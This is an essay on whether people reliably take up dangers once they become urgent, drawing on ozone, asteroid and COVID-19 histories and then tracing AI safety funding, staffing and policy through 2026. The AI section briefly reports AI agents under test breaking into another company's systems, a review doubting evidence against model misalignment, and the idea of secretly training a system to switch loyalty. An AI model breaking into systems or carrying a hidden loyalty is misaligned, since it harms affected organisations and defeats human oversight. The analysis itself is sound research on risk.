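If other people reliably take up dangers once they become urgent, history should contain many problems that a few people noticed and most ignored, until a large effort dealt with them in time. The ozone layer and asteroids are two of the best candidates. COVID-19 is a test of how quickly scientists can change subject once an emergency has begun. In all three cases, the late effort depended on work that a few people had done years earlier, often for a different reason.

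### Ozone

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1973 James Lovelock and his colleagues measured chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and reported that nearly all the CFCs of two common types ever made were still in the air. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, Lovelock's group wanted to use the gases to trace the movement of air, and wrote that their presence was "no conceivable hazard". A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified a hazard the group had missed. They argued that ultraviolet light would break CFCs apart in the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone.

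Other scientists could take up the idea quickly because research on the stratosphere was already under way. Congress had asked for research on whether supersonic airliners would damage the stratosphere, and *Pollution of the stratosphere* dates the resulting programme to the autumn of 1971. NASA continued the ozone research from 1976, according to the National Research Council's *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft Project* (1998). The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* reports that the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production in 1979.

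Then the public lost interest. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that making the two main CFCs at the 1977 rate would eventually destroy 5 to 7 per cent of the world's ozone, which didn't seem urgent. Research continued, and refrigerators still used CFCs.

The evidence that changed this came from Halley, a British research station in Antarctica. Its staff had measured ozone since 1956 to help forecast the weather and test theories of how the atmosphere circulates. The British Antarctic Survey's *Back to Basics* names only one other Antarctic station with an unbroken record from the 1950s, Argentine Islands. Joseph Farman, who supervised the measurements, says in Norton's *Interview of Joseph Farman* (1999) that he and a colleague reworked the whole series up to 1976 and found slight declines. The two stations' records disagreed, so he took the declines for noise.

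In the early 1980s the Survey considered ending the ozone measurements at Halley to save money, because nothing seemed to be changing. Jonathan Shanklin, a young physicist with no background in meteorology, was working through a backlog of handwritten readings that happened to cover the years when ozone had begun to fall. In May 1985 Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin reported the steep springtime decline. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which froze production of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and prepared the way for phasing them out. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues, 2015) puts the peak of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere at 1993, which was 19 years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

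MercoPress' *Forty years since the discovery of the ozone hole* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the treaty might have come up to ten years later without the three men at the Survey. That is probably too high. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had already reported very low ozone at another station in 1984, although NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* says that the full significance of his data was clear only after the Halley paper. NASA confirmed the hole from satellite records in 1986. Diplomats were also at work before the discovery and had signed a framework convention in March 1985. A delay of two or three years seems more likely than ten, but even that is a large effect for three people with an old instrument.

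The treaty prevented much greater damage, but it came too late to stop the hole from forming, and the hole may not heal fully until after 2070. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) points out that the threat proved far worse than forecast in the 1970s. Scientists had expected the clearest losses high above the tropics, and nobody had foreseen the chemistry that made the hole.

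*The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* estimates that, with instruments as good as today's satellites, people could first have detected the damage in the late 1950s, because industry had already been using carbon tetrachloride, which depletes ozone, as a solvent for decades. So for more than ten years no one worked on a real problem, and this neglect was not evidence against the problem because no one had the means to detect it.

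Governments also had an easier choice than they often do. Chemical companies could make substitutes for CFCs, and nobody had to give up refrigerators.

### Asteroids

In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Very few people were looking for other asteroids that might hit the Earth. Eleanor Helin and Eugene Shoemaker had been photographing the sky from Palomar in California since 1973, and a project called Spacewatch was starting in Arizona. David Morrison, who chaired a NASA study of the problem, often said that there were too few searchers to staff a McDonald's. At the beginning of 1990 astronomers knew of fewer than 200 asteroids whose orbits come near the Earth's.

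His 1992 study proposed a network of six telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. NASA didn't build it. In March 1993, Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet that had broken into pieces and was going to hit Jupiter. Astronomers had more than a year to prepare, and in July 1994 they pointed almost every large telescope at the planet. Some of the impacts left dark marks as wide as the Earth. That same week, a committee of the House of Representatives voted to make NASA plan a survey of large asteroids.

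In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. It spent only a few million dollars a year at first, and reached the goal two or three years late. The budget could be so small because others had already developed much of the technology. Spacewatch had spent the 1980s learning to find asteroids with electronic cameras and software instead of photographic plates, and the most productive of the new surveys used a telescope designed for the US Air Force to track satellites.

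NASA's inspector general reported that the agency's annual spending on near-Earth objects rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. The last doubling came after a small asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. By the mid-2020s NASA was spending more than $200 million a year, much of it on NEO Surveyor, a space telescope planned for launch in 2027. In 2022 NASA also crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

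By 2026 astronomers had found more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids, including nearly all of the largest. Congress had told NASA to find 90 per cent of those more than 140 metres across by 2020, but the surveys had found less than half. The White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget for 2026 by almost half, though it spared the new telescope. Congress rejected most of the cuts.

This is a success for the deferral argument, but a weak test of it. An asteroid a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, so waiting 18 years after the Alvarez paper carried a risk of about 1 in 28,000. People could have waited another century and very probably still been in time. The comet also made such a strong impression partly because a few searchers had found it 16 months before it hit Jupiter. If no one had searched the sky until asteroids became urgent, astronomers might have noticed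 only unexplained spots on Jupiter.

### COVID-19

Scientists took up COVID-19 faster than any subject before it. John Ioannidis and colleagues counted about 720,000 people who had written at least one paper on it by August 2021. They came from all 174 fields in the study's classification, including automobile engineering.

Funding grew just as fast. Hussain Lalani and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ* in 2023, traced $337 million of US public spending on the research behind the mRNA vaccines between 1985 and 2019. From January 2020 to March 2022 the government spent $31.6 billion on these vaccines, mostly to buy doses, which was more than 90 times as much as in the previous 35 years.

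Chinese scientists released the COVID-19 virus's genome in January 2020. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Until then, the usual example of fast vaccine development was the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which took about four years.

The vaccine makers could move so quickly because key research had been done before January 2020. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter mRNA so that it doesn't set off a harmful immune reaction. After the MERS outbreak of 2012, Barney Graham, Jason McLellan and others worked out how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize, and published the method in 2017. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech used both results, without which the $31.6 billion would have bought a vaccine that arrived later or worked less well.

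Other preparation had stopped when the last emergency ended. By 2016 Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi's group in Texas had manufactured a vaccine against SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, but couldn't find anyone to pay for human trials because SARS had disappeared. The group later used its experience to design a cheap COVID-19 vaccine, which India didn't authorise until the end of 2021.

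The response was extraordinarily fast, but countries had already reported about 1.5 million deaths by the day of the British authorisation.

### What late arrivals can do

A rush of newcomers helps less if they are bad at the new subject. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured this across about 26 million papers and a large set of patents. They scored each paper by comparing the journals it cites with those its authors had cited previously, from 0 for the same mix of journals to 1 for no overlap. They then looked at which papers were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year.

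Among papers from 2020, 7.4 per cent of those closest to their authors' earlier work reached the top 5 per cent by citations, compared with 2.2 per cent of those furthest from it. The penalty for changing subject has grown over five decades and appears at every career stage. COVID-19 papers drew unusually many citations, but they too did worse the further their authors had moved from their old subjects.

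Citations are an imperfect guide to usefulness, and a newcomer's paper may go uncited because established researchers don't know its author. If we still treat the ratio as a measure of productivity, one specialist is as productive as about 3.4 newcomers, and the 720,000 COVID-19 authors would be as productive as at least 210,000 specialists. The deferral argument still easily holds after that discount if the work can be divided among many people. But large numbers of people don't help with work that has to happen in order, such as the 15 years between Karikó and Weissman's discovery and the vaccines.

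Even students, who have little expertise to lose, face a penalty for changing discipline. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes who wanted to change discipline were less likely to get in. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely than others to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty. Even a handful of people already working on a problem could write such recommendations, but applicants who want to enter an empty field have no one to ask.

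It also takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied competitions in which the NIH set aside money for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared the money on offer, how close each scientist's earlier work was to the topic, and who applied, and from this inferred how much money it takes to make up for an unfamiliar subject. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers's summary for a general audience, puts the amount at about $4 million for a 30 per cent change in a scientist's research. A typical competition had only $2 million to $3 million for all its winners. An earlier version of the paper estimated that a fairly small change would take an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

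Familiarity with the topic affected the decision to apply much more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers measured the grants' effects by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic. Both effects faded after four to five years, which suggests that a burst of emergency funding may not create a lasting field.

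The $4 million also pays for research, and Myers found that these competitions attract more productive scientists, whose additional output may be worth more than the extra cost. At that price, moving 1,000 scientists would cost about $4 billion. A frightened government could easily afford this, but the few donors who care about a danger before it is urgent usually can't. Those donors may do better to look for scientists whose work is already close to the problem.

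### After the emergency

COVID-19 gave governments strong reasons to prepare for the next pandemic, but support for that work was fading within a few years. In September 2021 the White House proposed a plan costing $65 billion over seven to ten years, and Congress never funded most of it. In 2022 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which pays for vaccines against possible epidemics, asked donors for $3.5 billion and received pledges of about $1.5 billion. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Even so, spending stayed above its 2019 level.

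Voters may be part of the reason. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared presidential votes, disaster damage and federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. If relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes.

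Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and they accept that the next project would probably achieve less than the ones governments had already chosen. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. When damage in a county rose, relief spending rose too, but preparedness spending did not rise measurably.

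When Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from spending on shared benefits, they found that voters rewarded only the payments. Relief spent on clearing debris won no more votes than a flood wall, so their results don't quite show that voters prefer relief to prevention. Reducing an existential risk is a benefit shared by everyone, so a politician should expect few votes for it either before or after a scare.

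Other research gives a more favourable picture of voters. Michael Bechtel's work, described in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), suggests that people oppose spending on preparedness because they lack information about its advantages, not because they lack experience of disasters. A study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found that voters want more money for both, while legislators are still more willing to spend on relief. Both findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because people can favour flood defences and still not think about them when they vote. If so, a legislator who wants to be re-elected would be right to put relief first, and better information might change that only if it reached people near an election.

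### Do people sleepwalk into disasters?

Scott Adams, the *Dilbert* cartoonist, proposed a law that humanity always finds a way to avoid a disaster it can see coming slowly. His examples were nuclear war, the end of oil, the US national debt and the famines that Thomas Malthus expected. Ozone depletion and asteroids would fit his list better than some of these. A sceptic can reply that in a few of the cases no disaster was coming, and that several close calls during the Cold War look more like luck than avoidance.

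Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) argues that people who predict the future often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent a bad outcome, an error Schubert calls sleepwalk bias. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will react to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings, which are only about what will happen if nobody acts. A well-publicized prediction of disaster can prove false because it prompts people to act.

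Unlike Adams, Schubert accepts that people sometimes fail to respond to a danger in time. He thinks this is likely when, for example, the disaster arrives too quickly, people can't tell whether it is coming, or each country hopes that others will deal with it. He also warns that optimism can be self-defeating, because people who expect a danger to be dealt with may do less about it. The comments on his post include cases where observers were too confident. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War but failed, and many of the *Titanic*'s lifeboats left partly empty even though the ship took over two and a half hours to sink.

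The three histories suggest that whether people wake up depends on what kind of evidence they get.

| Danger | Scientific warning | Event that was hard to ignore | Large response | Warning to response | Event to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | CFC chemistry, 1974 | Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years | 2 years |
| Asteroids | Alvarez paper, 1980 | Comet hits Jupiter, 1994 | NASA's ten-year survey, 1998 | 18 years | 4 years |
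| Coronaviruses | SARS, 2003 | COVID-19, January 2020 | Vaccines, December 2020 | 17 years | 11 months |

The dates are partly a matter of judgement. The US ban on spray cans, for example, came only four years after the first warning about CFCs. But with any reasonable dates, people responded much faster to an event than to an argument. The ozone event happened over an almost empty continent and the asteroid event on another planet, so they did little or no harm at the time, whereas the coronavirus event was itself the disaster.

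Someone who wants to leave a problem to others should therefore ask whether the first obvious event would be harmless or catastrophic. If it would be harmless, the right-hand column is a reasonable guide, and help might come within a few years. If it would be the catastrophe itself, only the slower response to scientific arguments can prevent it, and judging by these histories, that response may take more than a decade.

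### The cases that history leaves out

We can't infer from three well-known successes how often people act in time. As one of Schubert's commenters noted, we would need a representative sample of warnings, and nobody has one.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is a less cheerful selection of 14 hazard histories, including asbestos, benzene, collapsing fish stocks and mad cow disease. It concludes that in many of them people clearly ignored early warnings, and sometimes "loud and late" ones. A British factory inspector reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not finish banning asbestos until 1999. These cases are no more representative than Adams's, since the Agency was looking for lessons about caution. They still refute his law, because the asbestos disaster was both slow and visible.

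Both lists also leave out dangers that no one ever worked on. Nobody had a reason to write the history of such a danger if it never struck. When one struck before anyone had studied it, historians usually remember it as a surprise rather than a neglected problem. Because we hear most about the dangers that somebody worked on, it looks as though every danger gets attention.

Some successes were also closer to failure than they appear. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his 1995 lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought that if industry had happened to base its refrigerants on bromine, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it. Equally able scientists and equally willing governments would then have acted too late.

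The historical record contains no failures to respond to an existential risk in time, because such a failure would leave no one to record it. If 1,000 worlds each faced a danger that would kill everyone unless the response came in time, historians on every surviving world would record a success, whether 900 worlds survived or only 50. Our own survival so far is therefore very poor evidence that people respond to such dangers in time.

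Every response described here also came from a society that was still functioning. COVID-19 killed well under 1 per cent of the world's population, and laboratories, vaccine factories and the electricity supply kept running while scientists responded. We can't infer from these cases how people would respond to a pandemic that killed a large share of scientists and factory workers in its first few months.

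## AI risk as a test case, from a handful of researchers to 2026

The danger from advanced AI is another test of the deferral argument. When Cotton-Barratt compared his two scenarios in 2015, only a handful of people worked on AI safety, the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing catastrophes. AI has since become far more capable, and companies, governments and voters have taken an interest. Nobody knows yet whether they acted in time, but we can see how fast the effort grew and where it came from.

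### Twelve years of funding

The best early figures come from Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017), which adds up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machines far more intelligent than people. In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California did almost all of this work and spent $1.75 million between them. Farquhar assumed that an industry researcher cost about $300,000 a year, and he left out mainstream computer science that might later prove relevant.

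The later figures come from funders, so they measure grants instead of budgets. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the totals for Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, with estimates of what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
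|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Budgets of AI safety organisations |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same (a forecast) |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2025 | About $570 million | Sum of the funders on Manifund's list |
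| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's commitments (expected) |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Sum of the funders on Manifund's list (expected) |

From the first row to the last, funding grew about a thousandfold, or 80 per cent a year on average. Growth was fastest at the end. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Both totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others, and they leave out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety work. The 2026 total also includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants it described in June as nearly final.

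Spending on AI itself has also grown. AI Impacts put equity deals with AI start-ups at about $5 billion in 2016, and safety spending that year was about 0.13 per cent of that. In 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion between them, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). The safety grants expected for the year are about 0.25 per cent of that. The comparison is crude, because the 2016 figure leaves out the large companies' own research and the 2026 figure includes buildings and equipment for other purposes. But safety funding grew about 280-fold between the two years and was still well under 1 per cent of the AI spending counted here.

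### How many people

At the end of 2016, MIRI was the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. Farquhar thought Google DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived. He estimated that OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each.

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, based on a 2025 estimate of 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. The 2025 estimate counts staff at organisations known for AI safety, and the same method gives about 400 for 2022. This method misses people in universities and companies who do similar work under another name, and it includes some people who spend much of their time on other things.

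Counting safety staff inside the AI companies is harder still. When the companies wouldn't give the columnist Parmy Olson their numbers, she asked the research firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 per cent. Anthropic objected that the figure of 119 attributed to it "materially understates" the real number. The 2025 estimate had put its safety staff at only 40. The true size of the field could easily be twice the usual figure, depending on who counts as a safety worker.

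By any of these counts, funding has grown faster than the number of people. Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it funds to ask for more computing power and for salaries high enough to attract the best candidates. Similarly, Farquhar noticed a decade earlier that a researcher who moved from a nonprofit to OpenAI could cost roughly ten times as much without doing ten times as much work. The thousandfold growth in funding therefore overstates the growth in effort, perhaps by a lot.

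Safety papers also grew as a share of those accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, judging by a language model's classification of titles and abstracts.

### When there was almost nowhere to work

In 2014 a person who accepted the argument for working on AI risk had few ways to act on it. Peter (2016), in *The AI Safety Landscape*, recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, complaining that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on the problem. Job seekers had two places to apply. Donors also had few choices, and it wasn't clear how much money the existing groups could use. According to *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* (2016), a new research centre at the Oxford institute had received $1.5 million and seemed to have enough for at least the rest of that year.

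This is the set-up work that Šimčikas described for new animal causes, and people did it over several years. Peter credits much of the change to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford institute's director, Nick Bostrom. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, then awarded a round of grants for small technical projects at universities. Farquhar expected that some researchers trained on those projects would be available to larger centres once the grants ended. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme.

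Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists other steps from the same period. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described the subject as a set of problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened, giving academics a place to work on the subject, and someone began an annual review of the research and the charities to help donors choose. Two new sources of grants appeared in 2017. None of this cost much by today's standards, and Farquhar warned that many of the academic grants would run out in 2018, with nothing certain to replace them.

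The field is now short of people. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main constraint is a lack of staff. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* adds that many critical gaps have attracted no good applications, so the funder has to find people to fill them. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into the field. This situation is close to what Dai predicted in his debate with Hanson.

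### The companies

In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of AI scientists in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The companies were slower to fund this work. Late that year the leading developers and some philanthropists set up a joint fund for safety research with a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

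By the summer of 2026 many employees of AI companies were alarmed. The public statement *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures from them by 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026). Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes a "preference cascade" in which one person's protest encouraged others to speak up. If that is right, the earlier quiet at the companies was partly pluralistic ignorance, and outsiders would have been wrong to take it as a sign that staff weren't worried.

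Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, next proposed slowing development of the most advanced AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". President Trump then got six companies to promise to police themselves.

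David Robinson, the former employee in the headline, had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He criticised the company for fixing problems only after they emerge, which is the deferral argument applied as company policy. He objected that this approach would fail if a loss of control were irreversible.

### Governments and voters

Politicians took up AI risk later than the companies did, and much of what they have produced so far is talk. Mowshowitz, in *AI #166*, mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders convened experts in spring 2026 to discuss existential risk. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligent AI and any system with certain warning traits, and would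 pause advanced development.

California, Illinois and New York have gone further and passed AI laws. But Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, reports that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill that would cancel most of their main provisions. He also thinks staff, journalists and campaigners have changed AI companies' behaviour a good deal for the modest effort involved.

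The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have begun to discuss AI risk. In September 2026 the United States announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump spoke of the need for "joint guardrails" without describing any, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay under human control. The US treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

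On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that humans must always control AI. He warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain will propose an agreement on oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks when it chairs the G20 in 2027. A British law will probably have to wait until after that.

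American voters mostly had other worries. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, found that candidates from both parties campaigned on AI in November, but focused on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI decided few races, that groups campaigning for safety did better than industry groups, and that strong legislation was now much more likely. The president would still have to sign it. A law that voters want because of their electricity bills might also reduce existential risk, but not all of this attention counts as effort on that risk.

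### Has the effort kept pace?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The deferral argument depends on events like this, which are hard to ignore and far short of a catastrophe. But the best evidence on whether safety work is keeping up isn't very encouraging.

In October the research group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their makers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was true as of July, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training in good behaviour. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".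 METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

This assessment covers one company at one time, and its conclusion might not hold for other companies. But if the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, that reason will stop applying as they improve, and they are improving quickly. In that case, safety research has to produce better evidence of safety before then. Funding has grown a thousandfold since 2014, but we can't tell from that whether the research will succeed in time.

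Whether AI safety still counts as neglected depends partly on what the effort is compared with. If alignment is a fixed intellectual problem, like proving a theorem, progress depends on the total amount of work, and the field is in a far better position than it was. If each new generation of models needs its own tests and safeguards, the work needed grows with the industry, and safety's tiny share of the money is more worrying. Each description probably fits part of the problem.

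### What the early workers changed

Someone who favours deferral can find much support in this history, because people did respond to the danger as it became easier to see. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median estimate of the time left until artificial general intelligence has fallen from 50 years in 2020 to about five. Over the same period, the problem attracted money, researchers and politicians. Coefficient Giving attributes its own acceleration largely to rapid progress in AI, the rise of systems that write software by themselves, and AI companies' soaring revenue.

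Many of those people had no obvious connection with the early field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences came from authors with a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only about one in six safety papers did. Some outsiders may have entered the field because of the pioneers' writing, and a paper on stopping users from tricking a chatbot may have little to do with existential risk. Still, AI safety research no longer seems to depend on a small circle.

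Much of the money for AI safety still comes from a few donors who were giving before AI became a political issue. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the total that Manifund expects for 2026, and most of its funds come from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also supplied almost half of the $63 million in grants recommended in the latest main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn has supported since 2019. In July 2026, *AI safety funder bulletin*, an earlier edition of Manifund's list, noted that AI's prominence hadn't yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. Latent interest among the wealthy had barely begun to turn into donations, though more may follow, and Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new philanthropy.

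Some early AI safety researchers also went on to hold important positions. Three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* signed the employees' statement in 2026, including Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic. Farquhar, who now works at Google, signed it too. Another signatory, Neel Nanda, was a mathematics undergraduate who had expected to go into finance or do a master's degree. He says talking to 80,000 Hours made AI safety seem a realistic career, and he now leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models.

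These examples show that the pioneers contributed to the later effort, but not how much of it would have happened anyway. Powerful chatbots would have alarmed some people even if no one had written *Superintelligence*. Without the early work, the field would probably still have grown, but later. If that work brought the growth forward by only two years, then without it Coefficient Giving would have committed about $168 million in 2026 instead of more than $1 billion, and fewer organisations would have been ready to spend the money. A two-year delay could matter a great deal if transformative AI is five years away, but would hardly matter if it is decades away.

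The value of a donation in 2014 depends on the same unknown. A donation of $17,500 that year would have increased the field's spending by 1 per cent. If it had no influence on anyone else, it bought $17,500 worth of work. But if it made every later year's spending 1 per cent higher, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model, it added about $18.5 million in 2026 alone. The true value must lie somewhere between these figures, which differ by a factor of about 1,000. The history of funding can't narrow the range much, because nobody can observe what later spending would have been without the early donations.

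Early concern about AI risk may also have brought the danger closer. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they thought Google's purchase of DeepMind had put AI under dangerous corporate control, and Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic as a company more focused on safety. Both companies now build some of the most capable AI systems in the world. People who worry about AI can reasonably disagree about whether these companies have made it safer, but anyone who credits the people who raised the concern early with the later safety work should also ask how much they contributed to the race to build more capable systems.

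Like Hanson's forecast, the Metaculus median in 2020 could have misled people about when to start. Someone who trusted it and planned to begin work 20 years before the expected date would have waited until 2050, about two decades after the technology is now forecast to arrive.

### Parts of the problem that still have few people

The growth has been uneven. The main machine-learning conferences accepted 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026. Of these, 657 were about interpreting the inner workings of models and 457 were about training models to behave as intended. Nine were about control, which means limiting the harm a model could do if it were misaligned, and two were about the welfare of AI systems. Conferences favour technical subjects, so these numbers understate work on policy and philosophy, but headcounts show a similar gap.

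80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled concentration of power among the three most pressing problems, yet thinks only tens of people work on it directly. It gives no proper source for that number, which is best read as a rough impression. The worry is that a small group could use AI to seize or keep control of a country. A dictator today needs many soldiers and officials to obey. If AI systems did their jobs, one person might be able to command all the systems, and someone could secretly train a system to switch its loyalty later.

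According to the same account, only a handful of people work on how to treat digital minds. If some AI systems turn out to be conscious, using them as tools could be seriously wrong, but giving them full rights might let them dominate the world through their numbers. A related problem is gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems do what their users ask but economic and military competition slowly pushes humans out of every important decision. 80,000 Hours has seen no convincing proposal for preventing this.

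MacAskill's idea of latent demand helps explain the pattern. A company can't sell a model that ignores instructions, so it has commercial reasons to pay for much alignment work. It has far less reason to pay for research into whether its own executives could become too powerful, and governments that hope to gain from AI may not want to fund it either. AI systems can't vote or donate, and the public doesn't yet know whether they have interests to protect. A few funders do support work on AI welfare. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, includes it among its priorities, and Longview Philanthropy has had a private fund for digital minds.

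The small headcounts may leave out people whose knowledge is relevant. Historians and political scientists have studied coups, surveillance and the loyalty of armies for generations, mostly without considering AI. Someone who wanted to work on concentration of power could ask them specific questions, as the researchers on mirror bacteria asked immunologists and ecologists.

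## How to use neglectedness when ranking existential-risk research

A report that only tens of people work on AI-enabled concentration of power, or that nobody works on some stranger danger, isn't enough to rank the problem. The ranking also depends on whether effort is as scarce as it looks, why it is scarce, and whether it will stay scarce. Each answer can change the ranking a lot, so the steps below work through one example with numbers.

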